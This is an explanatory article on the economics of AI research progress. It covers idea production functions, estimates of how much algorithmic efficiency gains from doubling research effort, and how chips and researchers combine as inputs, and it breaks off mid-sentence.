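# How the output of AI research depends on the hardware base

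## Research effort, algorithms and hardware: the quantities involved

AI models have improved for two broad reasons. Developers train them with more computing power, and researchers find methods that get more out of the same computing power. Forecasters call the improvement in methods algorithmic progress, which includes new model architectures, better training procedures and better selection of training data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated its pace from more than 200 evaluations of language models spanning 2012 to 2023. It found that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, a gain of a little under threefold a year. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 5 to 14 months, or a gain of between 1.8-fold and fivefold a year.

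Hardware grew at least as fast over the same period. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) collects estimates that the computing power used to train an AI model has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that the total stock of AI chips now grows about 3.3-fold a year. A researcher in 2023 therefore had better ideas to build on than a researcher in 2012, and far more machines to test new ones on. Forecasts for a world in which chip supply stalls depend on how much of the gain in efficiency came from research alone and how much required the growth in hardware. So do forecasts in which AI systems take over AI research and speed it up without new chips.

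### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Training compute (T) is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train one model. Algorithmic efficiency (A) is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a certain level took 10^24 FLOP last year and takes half that now, A has doubled.

Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The training time needed to match its prediction error on text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. By this measure, A rose 700-fold, which is between nine and ten doublings, or about 2.5-fold a year. But GPT-2 is very weak by present standards, and Cunningham and colleagues note that a fuller account would also consider what models can do in use and whether the gain differs between small and large training runs.

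Effective compute is the product A × T. A developer who trains with four times as many operations as before, using algorithms three times as efficient, has twelve times the effective compute. Ho and colleagues build effective compute from two parts, the effective number of parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) and the effective amount of training data. A training run takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the data, and better algorithms make a model perform as though it had more parameters, or more data, than it has. If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every eight months, because the two rates add: 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

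Analysts can rarely observe A directly. They usually estimate how much capability the growth in training compute alone would have produced and credit the rest to algorithms, much as economists credit to "productivity" the growth that labour and capital don't explain. The rest therefore includes the effect of anything the analyst left out. The estimate by Ho and colleagues covers only pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text, so it excludes later improvements such as fine-tuning or prompting a model to reason in steps.

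### Labour and the uses of compute in research

AI companies use chips in their research to train the models they release, to run experiments, and to run AI systems that do research work. Experimental compute (E) is the computing power that researchers spend on trial runs, which test an idea and do not end in a released model. E can be much larger than the compute used for final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute went into final training runs in 2024. Inference compute for research (K) is the computing power used to run finished AI systems on research tasks, such as writing the code for an experiment. It excludes inference for paying customers. K was probably small until coding agents arrived. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown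 100-fold in six months, but outsiders still have almost no data on how large that share is.

Research labour (L) is the quantity of human research work. Economists use elasticity to measure how strongly each of these inputs affects progress. The elasticity of an output to an input is the percentage change in the output caused by a 1% change in the input, with the other inputs held fixed. If 1% more experimental compute gave 0.5% more research effort, the elasticity would be 0.5. If it stayed at that value, doubling experimental compute would multiply research effort by 2^0.5, or about 1.41.

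Cunningham and colleagues combine L, E and K into a single index, research effort (R). R grows at a weighted average of its inputs' growth rates, where each weight is the elasticity of R to that input. If a company buys the cheapest effective mix of inputs, each elasticity equals that input's share of the research budget. For a laboratory that spends a third of its budget on researchers and two thirds on experimental compute, doubling the compute without hiring anyone multiplies R by 2^(2/3), an increase of 59%. This calculation works for modest changes in the mix. How far compute and people can replace each other is discussed later.

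### The idea production function

The economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 an equation that relates research to the growth of productivity in a whole economy. Later authors applied it to single technologies, and then to AI. In its AI form it reads:

dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which algorithmic efficiency rises. (Many versions include a constant multiplier, which a suitable choice of units removes.) Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, which is easier to interpret:

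growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more research is done at the same time. Doubling research effort R multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ, which is 2 if λ = 1 and about 1.41 if λ = 0.5. λ falls below 1 when people duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results, which economists call the "stepping on toes" effect.

The exponent β (beta) describes how past progress affects the difficulty of further progress. Each time A doubles, the growth rate that a fixed amount of effort can sustain falls by a factor of 2^β, so it halves when β = 1. If β = 0, ideas get no harder to find and constant effort gives steady exponential growth for ever, as in Paul Romer's 1990 growth model. The form 1−β in the first equation can mislead, because for any β between 0 and 1 the absolute gains in A grow as A rises, even though each further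 *percentage* gain takes more work than the last.

The return to research (r) puts both exponents into one number. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, derive it for a field in which efficiency grows at a steady rate. A steady growth rate means that R^λ / A^β stays constant, so the numerator and the denominator have to grow in step. When R doubles, the numerator rises by a factor of 2^λ. For A^β to rise by the same factor, A itself has to rise by a factor of 2^(λ/β). One doubling of research effort therefore goes with λ/β doublings of efficiency:

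r = λ/β = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of R)

Very different fields can have the same value of r. Research with no duplication and steeply rising difficulty (λ = 1, β = 1) has r = 1, and so does research with a lot of duplication and milder difficulty (λ = 0.5, β = 0.5).

Another common definition of r uses the research stock, which is research effort added up over all past time. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, defines r as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles once. Solving the Jones equation relates this definition to λ and β. Once A has risen far above its starting level, A^β is proportional to the running total of R^λ. If λ = 1, that total is the research stock, and A is proportional to the stock raised to the power 1/β, so r = 1/β. If λ is below 1, the two definitions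 still agree as long as effort grows exponentially, as it roughly has in AI. They differ when effort is flat, because a doubling of the stock then brings 1/β doublings of efficiency. This is more than λ/β, since the same work spread over a longer time involves less duplication.

The size of r makes a large difference within a few doublings. The table starts both the stock and efficiency at 1.

| Research stock | A if r = 0.5 | A if r = 1 | A if r = 2 |
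|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 8 | 2.83 | 8 | 64 |

Suppose a model initially takes 10^24 FLOP to train. After the research stock doubles three times, training an equally capable model takes about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP if r = 0.5, 1.25 × 10^23 if r = 1, and 1.6 × 10^22 if r = 2. Doubling efficiency requires four times the research stock when r = 0.5 and 1.41 times when r = 2.

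Steady effort does not produce steady growth in any of the three columns. If the existing stock of research equals one year's work at the present rate, doubling it takes one year the first time, two years the second and four the third. Efficiency keeps growing exponentially only if research effort does too. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains that if AI systems did all the research and their output rose in proportion to A, progress on a constant stock of chips would speed up without limit for r above 1 and slow down for r below 1. Published estimates of r for AI fall on both sides of 1.

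Eth and Davidson give some reasons for the equation's general shape. Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, and a typical idea improves efficiency by some proportion, so exponential growth in work should yield exponential growth in efficiency at a different rate. Transistors and solar panels have followed a similar pattern for decades, with costs falling by a roughly constant fraction for each doubling of cumulative production. But Eth and Davidson call much of this evidence speculative or indirect, and they count the formula among the assumptions that could overturn their analysis. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, are more sceptical. Jones wrote the equation for an economy whose inputs grow by a few percent a year, and it places no limit on how much research can run in parallel, so an enormous workforce would produce enormous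 progress at once. Real researchers still have to wait for experiments to finish. The equation is a reasonable way to account for past progress, since effort and efficiency both grew quickly but fairly smoothly. The doubts matter more for forecasts of sudden change.

### Two questions in one

Whether a doubling of research still buys a doubling of progress is really two questions, and hardware complicates both.

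Doubling research effort doubles A if r = 1, but it is hard to know what to count as effort. Erdil and colleagues warn that an analyst who counts only researchers may miss the contribution of growing experimental compute to software progress. Suppose that over some years efficiency rises eightfold, the number of researchers fourfold and experimental compute sixteenfold. Counting only researchers gives three doublings of efficiency for two doublings of effort, so r = 1.5. Giving researchers and compute equal weight gives three doublings of effort, the average of two and four, so r = 1. The second estimate is lower because it attributes part of the same progress to compute.

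The product A × T assumes that doubling A adds the same capability at every size of training run, because it treats twice the efficiency as equivalent to twice the training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses a line relating capability to the logarithm of training compute to distinguish this case from the alternative. An algorithm that raises the whole line adds the same capability at any compute budget, which is scale-invariant progress. An algorithm that makes the line steeper adds more capability at large budgets than at small ones, which is scale-dependent progress.

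Many improvements in ordinary computer science depend on scale. Replacing a method that needs about n² steps to handle n items with one that needs n × log₂(n) makes the work about 100 times as fast for a thousand items and about 50,000 times as fast for a million. If AI algorithms behave even partly like this, no single value of A describes them. Suppose that a new training method needs half the compute to match a run of 10^20 FLOP, but only a tenth to match a run of 10^25 FLOP. A would have risen twofold at the smaller scale and tenfold at the larger. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, conclude that where algorithms are scale-dependent, the apparent rate of progress depends on the baseline the analyst picks.

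The answers can also differ. For example, efficiency at the largest training runs might double each time research effort doubles, even though part of each efficiency gain came from the runs having grown large enough to benefit from ideas researchers already had.

Hardware affects the progress that research produces in three ways. First, researchers need chips for their trial runs, so a growing stock of chips increases research effort. Second, some algorithms save proportionally more compute on larger training runs, so their value rises as those runs grow. Third, some discoveries may require large experiments. Josephson (2025) argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate.

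## Does doubling research effort double efficiency? The estimates

Most estimates of the return to AI research, r, divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Both rates are hard to measure. With the figures analysts have mostly used, r is close to 1, so doubling research effort roughly doubles efficiency. With a newer and less certain figure, r is near 2.

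### The growth-ratio formula

Growth rates are easiest to handle as logarithms. A quantity that triples in a year has a log growth rate of ln 3, or about 1.10, and one that doubles has a rate of ln 2, or about 0.69. Here, g_A is the log growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and g_R is the log growth rate of research effort.

In this notation, the return to research under steady growth is:

r = g_A / g_R

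The analyst therefore needs only two growth rates, not separate estimates of λ and β. This is an advantage because attempts to estimate the exponents separately have produced odd results. Ho and Whitfill mention earlier estimates of λ above 1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Erdil and colleagues still call the ratio the "naive" method and consider it good only for rough estimates.

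Without steady growth the ratio is wrong in a predictable direction. Taking logarithms of the Jones equation shows how the pace of progress itself changes:

yearly change in log g_A = λ × g_R − β × g_A

With steady growth, the left side is zero and the ratio equals λ/β. The ratio is too low while progress is accelerating, because the left side is then positive, and too high while progress is slowing. Suppose λ and β are both 1, so the true r is 1. Research effort has long grown at 0.5 a year, and then its growth rate jumps to 1.0. On the day of the jump, efficiency is still growing at 0.5, so the ratio gives r = 0.5. It gives 0.73 after one year and 0.88 after two.

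The error lasts longer when the inputs grow more slowly. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate that the adjustment in AI has a half-life of months, because compute has been growing so quickly. In an economy whose research effort grows by 4% a year, the same calculation with λ = 1 gives a half-life of about 17 years.

It is uncertain whether AI progress has been steady. Cunningham and colleagues consider the historical rate smooth enough to use the formula as a benchmark, though they don't expect it to hold if AI systems begin to speed up research. Ho and colleagues tested for a change by letting the rate differ before and after a chosen year. They found faster progress after every cutoff they tried, from 2016 to 2020, but the difference was large only for 2017, and they warn that the test is too weak to detect modest changes.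 *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* describes long periods of small refinements separated by rare changes of architecture. If that is right, a steady rate is at best a long-run average, and a ratio taken over two or three years depends heavily on whether that period includes one of the big changes.

The growth of research effort is a weighted average:

g_R = S_L × g_L + S_E × g_E + S_K × g_K

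Here S is each input's share of research spending. It can stand in for the input's elasticity because a sensible company divides its budget so that the last dollar buys the same amount of research wherever it goes. Suppose compute takes two thirds of the budget. Buying 1% more compute then costs 0.67% of the budget. Spending that money on 0.67% more of every input would raise research effort by 0.67%, so spending it all on compute raises effort by the same amount.

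Cunningham and colleagues also give a shortcut for calculating g_R, which is to subtract the average growth in input prices from the growth in total research spending. Spending totals may be easier to obtain than separate counts of people and chips, but no existing price index suits AI research, where compute gets rapidly cheaper and salaries do not.

### How fast algorithmic efficiency has grown

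Several later calculations of r take their value of g_A from the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. The study starts from a scaling law, a formula for how a model's loss falls as the model and its training data grow. (Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text.) In simplified form:

loss = a / N^p + b / D^q

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and a, b, p and q are constants. Ho and colleagues replace N and D with effective parameters and effective data, which grow exponentially with the model's publication date. A regression finds the growth rates and constants that best match the losses of real models.

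They collected more than 400 language models with results on three standard collections of text, of which about 231 had all the data the regression needs. They tried around 90 versions of the formula and judged each by how well it predicted results for models left out of the fit. The version they preferred explained about 91% of the variation in those results. It gives a doubling time of 8.4 months, or 2.7-fold growth a year, which later authors usually round to threefold. Pooling the ten best versions gives 7.8 months, with a much wider 95% interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

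This figure is a historical average. The formula assumes exponential growth, so the regression gives a single rate for 2012 to 2023, even if progress varied from year to year. Ho and colleagues point out that this rate implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2014 and 2023, and that nothing in their data directly shows a gain that large. Developers enlarged their models and improved their algorithms at the same time, which makes the two contributions hard to separate.

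The regression covers only pretraining. Whitfill and colleagues get closer to the whole process, including post-training (fine-tuning and other later stages), by starting from what models can do. They use the time horizon published by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes in 50% of attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need for the task.

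Whitfill and colleagues estimate algorithmic progress from the growth in models' time horizon, which doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, a log growth rate of roughly 1.19 a year. Within two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, developers used nearly the same algorithms at several sizes, and there a 1% increase in training compute went with an increase of about 0.454% in the time horizon. Dividing 1.19 by 0.454 gives about 2.6, the log rate at which effective compute must have grown to produce the trend. Subtracting the growth in actual training compute leaves 1.265 for algorithms, or 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 0.667 to 3.614, or about twofold to 37-fold. The researchers advise caution because the 0.454 comes from only two families of models.

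Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026) collects other recent estimates, which are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives sixfold a year by its main method and twentyfold by an alternative. Ho also lists the 2024 result with updated data and an interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold, far wider than the original.

Some estimates use a simpler method than regression. The analyst picks a level of capability, finds the models that reached it with less and less compute, and measures how fast the required compute fell. With only a handful of models, this method can give absurd results. For example, GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated to a year, that is an efficiency gain of 5^12, or more than 200 million-fold.

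Ho's own best guess for the whole process, including post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. Ho reached this figure by judgement rather than from a single calculation, and says it might change from one day to the next. There is too little public data on post-training compute to estimate that part of the trend reliably. A tenfold annual rate is a log growth rate of 2.30, about twice the 1.10 of a threefold rate.

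### Chess engines and other software

Before anyone had usable data on the inputs to language-model research, Epoch AI used the methods of Erdil and colleagues to estimate r for older kinds of software. The best data came from Stockfish, a free chess engine. Its developers measure how much each new version improves playing strength, and Epoch AI converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have produced the same improvement. It measured research effort by the number of tests run on proposed changes. The estimate was r = 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This gives a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 1.1, so the data do not rule out a value above 1.

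Stockfish is unusual in having a detailed record of both progress and effort. Progress was uneven, as the engine's efficiency jumped in 2020 when its developers added a neural network. Effort here means the number of experiments, whereas most other studies count people.

Epoch AI also estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), linear programming (finding the best plan under linear constraints) and SAT solvers (programs that work out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once). The median estimate was above 1 in all four fields, but none was significantly above 1. For each field, Epoch AI measured progress only as an average growth rate over a period of years, and measured effort as the number of authors publishing relevant papers. It started from a broad range of plausible values for r and updated it on that single data point. One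 data point is not enough to test whether the Jones equation fits the field, and Epoch AI gives these results less weight than the chess result.

For comparison, Epoch AI cites an r of about 0.32 for the American economy as a whole, and its own replication gave 0.25. Doubling research raises productivity by about 25% at r = 0.32, and raises efficiency by about 78% at the Stockfish value of 0.83. Software research seems unusually productive, even if r is below 1.

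Erdil and colleagues found that often none of their measures of research effort met a basic test, which is to predict progress better than the assumption that effort has no effect (λ = 0). Hardly anyone would conclude from this that research is useless. When progress and effort both rise smoothly, a constant rate of progress fits the record about as well as one that responds to effort, and only ups and downs in effort could distinguish the two.

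It is also unclear whose effort should count. For chess engines, the analyst could count only the people working on the leading engines or everyone who works on game-playing programs. Narrow counts tend to grow faster in a young field because they start from almost nothing, and faster growth in measured effort lowers the estimate of r.

### Papers, staff and chips

Ho and Whitfill (2025) made the same kind of estimate for language models, using two measures of research effort. The first was the number of published papers on natural language processing and deep learning, taken from the research catalogue OpenAlex. They again started with a broad range of possible values for r and updated it using the data. Their central estimate was above 1, and higher than those for computer vision and reinforcement learning. They report that the 90% credible interval is also above 1, but the intervals for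 all three fields are very wide and overlap.

They regard the number of papers as a poor proxy for research effort. Much of AI research consists of training models, which a count of papers does not measure directly. The count also misses ideas from neighbouring fields. For example, the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, relies on residual connections, which let information skip past a layer of the network. The inspiration for these came largely from computer vision. Counting every computer vision paper would not fix this, because most of them have nothing to do with language models.

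Their other measure uses the inputs of one company, OpenAI, from 2022 to 2025. They take log growth rates of 1.3 a year for compute and 0.85 for staff, and they estimate from OpenAI's spending that compute has a weight of about 0.67. For efficiency they use 1.1, the familiar threefold a year. The arithmetic is:

g_R = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

r = 1.1 / 1.15 = 0.96

So research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year and efficiency about threefold. If Ho and Whitfill had counted only staff, r would have been 1.1 / 0.85, or about 1.3. Doubling effort would then correspond to a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency instead of slightly less than twofold.

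The estimate of r depends little on the exact weight given to compute. Ho and Whitfill consider weights from 0.59 to 0.75 plausible, and over that range r falls only from 0.99 to 0.93. The estimate depends much more on how fast efficiency grows. The 2024 regression's 95% interval for the doubling time of efficiency is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which gives values of r from 0.5 to 1.6 in the same formula.

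The growth figure for compute is also uncertain, because it comes from data on OpenAI's annual spending. If it measures growth in dollars, the amount of compute grew faster, since the price of an operation falls every year. If the price fell by 30% a year, for example, compute would have grown at 1.66, research effort at 1.39, and r would be 0.79.

Including academic research, by contrast, would probably raise the estimate of r. OpenAI builds on work from universities, whose staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than those of AI companies, so adding academic inputs would lower g_R. Ho and Whitfill note, however, that ideas from outside the big companies may be less useful because nobody knows whether they will work on the largest models. There is also no good record of how much compute academics have used over the years, so the size of the correction is unknown.

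The figures also cover different periods. The input figures describe OpenAI alone after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, while the threefold figure for efficiency describes the whole field from 2012 to 2023. Dividing one by the other is valid only if efficiency kept rising at its old average rate while OpenAI's inputs grew at their new one.

### Threefold or tenfold?

Cunningham and colleagues reach almost the same value of r with rounder numbers. They take threefold yearly growth for efficiency, for researchers and for experimental compute, which gives:

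r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1

When all inputs grow at the same rate, the spending shares don't affect the result, because any weighted average of equal numbers is that number. This is useful because outsiders know little about the shares, but assuming equal growth requires a generous figure for staff. The cited estimates of staff growth at frontier companies range from twofold to threefold a year. With twofold growth in staff and a weight of one third on labour, r would be about 1.14. The staff figures also count all employees, not only researchers, and growth in the world's total stock of AI chips is used as a proxy for growth in experimental compute.

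Cunningham and colleagues leave inference compute out of the calculation because they think its share of spending is still low and because their efficiency figure dates from before coding agents were common. They recognise that the hundredfold rise at OpenAI implies much faster growth of research effort today. How much faster depends on the share of the research budget that inference reached. With everything else unchanged, the spending-share method would add only about 5% to research effort if that share rose from 0.05% to 5%, but over 40% if it rose from 0.3% to 30%. Neither figure includes improvements in the AI systems, which allow more research to be done with each unit of inference compute.

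The tenfold estimate of progress has a much larger effect. The table shows r for different values of g_A and g_R. The r value of 1 comes from Cunningham and colleagues, and the others are calculated by dividing g_A by g_R, using published growth rates.

| Yearly growth of efficiency | Inputs counted as research effort | Yearly growth of effort | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | OpenAI's staff | 2.3-fold | 1.3 |
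| 3-fold | OpenAI's compute | 3.7-fold | 0.85 |
| 3-fold | OpenAI's staff and compute | 3.2-fold | 0.96 |
| 3-fold | Staff and compute, rounded | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | Staff and compute, rounded | 3-fold | 1.15 |
| 10-fold | Staff and compute, rounded | 3-fold | 2.1 |

At r = 2.1, doubling research effort would multiply efficiency by more than four. Raising the estimate of efficiency growth from threefold to tenfold multiplies estimates of r by only 2.1, rather than the several-fold increase Epoch AI expects, because r depends on the logarithm of that growth. The uncertainty is larger than this correction. If inputs grow threefold, Ho's 80% interval for efficiency growth, from twofold to fiftyfold, corresponds to values of r from 0.6 to 3.6.

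Even if the tenfold figure is right, there are reasons to be cautious about an r of 2.1. Ho thinks progress may have sped up with the recent rise of post-training. If so, the tenfold rate is new, and the formula only applies to a sustained rate. A jump from threefold to tenfold without a matching jump in staff and chips would also be hard to explain in the Jones model with a fixed r. It would suggest that the count of inputs is missing something that grew quickly, such as spending on training data or the research work of AI systems. Including it would raise g_R and lower the estimate of r.

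An estimate near 1 therefore uses better-documented growth rates than an estimate near 2, but an older and narrower measure of progress. Both estimates also attribute the whole measured efficiency gain to research effort, although training runs were growing rapidly over the same period.

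## Hardware as an ingredient of research

AI researchers usually find out whether an idea works by training models. To test a change to an architecture, they train one model with the change and one without it, often at several sizes, and compare the results. Each test occupies chips that could be doing something else. The growth in hardware therefore let researchers test more ideas each year, and on larger models, in addition to letting companies release larger models.

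### Where research compute goes

The best-known estimate of how an AI company divides its computing power is Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI started from press reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion that year on training, $1.8 billion on running models for users, and $1 billion on "research compute", a figure that spreads the cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes research compute about $2 billion. It then added research and training together, because outsiders don't know where OpenAI draws the line between them, and got a total of about $5 billion of research and development (R&D) compute.

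Epoch AI estimated the cost of training the models that OpenAI released or announced from the second quarter of 2024 to the end of the first quarter of 2025. For the largest, GPT-4.5, it estimates that the final training run used 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric midpoints of those ranges give a cost of about $390 million. All the final runs together cost about $500 million, roughly a tenth of what OpenAI spent on R&D compute.

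The result for one company in one year could be an exception. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) repeated the calculation for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

| Company and period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
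|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, but this is an underestimate because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a similar split for OLMo 3, a family of open models.

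The rest pays for trial runs at various sizes, models that the company never releases, and synthetic data, which is training material that AI models generate. Some of the synthetic data goes into released models, so 90% is an upper bound on the share of OpenAI's R&D compute that was experimental compute (E) in the strict sense. The figures also measure dollars rather than operations. Denain and Wu point out that experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, through failed jobs, debugging and waiting. If experiments got half as many operations per dollar as final runs, OpenAI's 90% of spending would still be about 82% of operations.

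Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final training runs, because they can copy what the leaders found and skip much of the experimentation. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to show whether it holds in general.

AI agents have since started using research compute too. OpenAI says, as quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, that the share of research compute going to internal coding inference rose 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. The share was therefore at most 1% at the start of that period, and it more than doubled each month on average. The agents run on chips that could otherwise run experiments, so unless the company adds hardware, more inference compute for research (K) means less experimental compute.

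### How fast the hardware has grown

The usual estimate is that AI hardware has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7-fold to 4.1-fold. Epoch AI converted the chips that Nvidia, Google and other designers sold in each quarter into the equivalent number of H100s, then fitted an exponential trend. This gives the growth rate of sales, which matches that of the installed stock only if sales have grown steadily for some time.

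Epoch AI's newer estimate, from October 2026, is that sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. When sales growth slows like this, the stock keeps growing faster than sales for a while, because the earlier surge left the stock small compared with each new year's sales.

The world's stock of AI chips is a rough guide to research, since most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI companies. Figures for OpenAI are more direct. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew 17-fold in two years, from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The estimate is based on the electrical power OpenAI has disclosed for its data centres.

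Users took a growing share of OpenAI's compute. About three quarters of its compute spending went to R&D in 2024, and about half of its compute did in 2025. If those proportions also hold for year-end capacity, R&D compute grew about threefold in 2025, while total capacity grew 4.5-fold. This rough calculation supports the threefold growth in experimental compute that Cunningham and colleagues assume when they estimate r, the return to research. Using total capacity instead would overstate the growth of research effort and understate r.

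### Most of the research stock is recent

When research effort grows quickly, recent work makes up most of the research stock. For example, if effort triples every year, a field that does 1 unit of research in its first year does 3, 9 and 27 units in the next three. Its stock after four years is 40 units, and 27 of them, or 68%, come from the last year. Over a longer history, the last year's share approaches two thirds.

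The same assumption gives the doubling time. If effort has always grown at a log rate of g a year, the stock equals current effort divided by g, and it grows at the same rate as effort:

stock = R / g

doubling time = ln 2 / g = 0.69 / 1.10 = 0.63 years, or 7.6 months

Since 1/1.10 is about 0.91 years, all the research ever done in the field amounts to about eleven months of work at the current rate. By contrast, in a field whose effort grows by 4% a year, the last year supplied about 4% of all the research done so far, and that total takes almost 18 years to double.

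Much of this recent research required recent hardware. If a company's chips also triple every year, it installed two thirds of them in the past year. Suppose compute has a weight of two thirds in research effort, and staff and compute both tripled over the past year. If the company had hired the same people but added no chips, its research effort would have grown 1.44-fold instead of threefold, and the year's addition to the stock would have been a third smaller.

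### Combining people and chips

That calculation relies on a particular way of combining the inputs, the Cobb–Douglas function, which economists have used since the 1920s. With only research labour (L) and experimental compute, it reads:

R = E^s × L^(1−s)

The hardware share s is the elasticity of research effort to experimental compute, and it is constant in this function. One percent more compute adds s percent to research effort, regardless of how many chips a laboratory has per researcher. Extra people therefore always help. With s = 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers on the same chips produce ten times as much research effort, and a million times as many produce a thousand times as much.

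This is hard to believe at the extremes. A million researchers sharing one small cluster would spend most of their time waiting for it. The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function allows for such a bottleneck:

R = [s × E^ρ + (1−s) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

All three quantities are multiples of their present values, so each starts at 1. The new parameter ρ (rho) determines how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1−ρ). If ρ is above 0, σ is above 1 and the inputs are substitutes, so a laboratory can make up for a shortage of one with enough of the other. If ρ is below 0, σ is below 1 and the inputs are complements, so the scarcer one limits the output. As ρ approaches 0, σ approaches 1 and the CES function becomes Cobb–Douglas.

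When the inputs are complements, fixed hardware puts a ceiling on research effort. If ρ = −0.2 (σ = 0.83), both weights are 0.5 and compute stays at 1, then L^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and the sum in the brackets falls from 1 towards 0.5. The outer exponent is 1/(−0.2) = −5, so research effort rises towards 0.5^(−5) = 32. Unlimited labour on today's chips would therefore do 32 times as much research as today's staff.

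| Labour, with compute fixed | Research effort if σ = 1 | Research effort if σ = 0.83 | Research effort if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 10 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 1 million times | 1,000 | 24 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 32 | 2 |

With σ = 0.83, the result for ten times the labour is close to the Cobb–Douglas one, so the two functions would be hard to tell apart using data from modest changes in staffing. The ceiling, s^(1/ρ), is very sensitive to ρ. With equal weights, it is 1,024 for ρ = −0.1 (σ = 0.91) but less than 6 for ρ = −0.4 (σ = 0.71). That difference in σ would be hard to detect in most economic data.

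The ceiling also depends on the weight given to compute. Raising that weight from a half to two thirds lowers the ceiling for ρ = −0.2 from 32 to 7.6. These ceilings are on research effort, R, and the speed of progress rises with R^λ. The two rise equally if λ = 1, but if λ = 0.5, a 32-fold rise in effort makes progress only 5.7 times as fast.

### What a budget reveals

Nobody can observe the research function directly, but companies' budgets provide evidence about it. If a laboratory minimizes the cost of its research, then, as the estimates of r assumed, compute's share of research spending equals the elasticity of research effort with respect to compute.

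Cunningham and colleagues also assume that doubling every input doubles R. This assumption is harmless because R is an index without natural units and λ can absorb any other returns to scale. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. If compute accounted for the rest, s was about two thirds.

The equality fails if the company misjudges what helps its research. Cunningham and colleagues still consider the shares informative, because the shares reflect what the company believes each input is worth. The equality also fails if the company can't buy as many chips as it wants at the going price. Suppose a laboratory spends half its budget on compute, but its supplier has sold out, and one more dollar of compute would add twice as much research as one more dollar of pay. The elasticity of research to compute is then two thirds, not one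 half. Chip shortages would therefore lead analysts who rely on spending shares to underestimate the importance of hardware.

Even a perfectly run laboratory's budget shows its elasticities only for its current mix of people and chips. In the CES example with σ = 0.83, the elasticity to compute starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.8 once labour has grown a thousandfold. At the start, the laboratory would split its budget evenly whatever the value of σ, so an analyst couldn't estimate σ from that budget alone. To estimate it, the analyst has to see how laboratories change their mix when the relative prices of people and compute change.

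### Four laboratories and two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first such estimate for frontier AI companies. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. For a company that minimises costs, the CES function implies:

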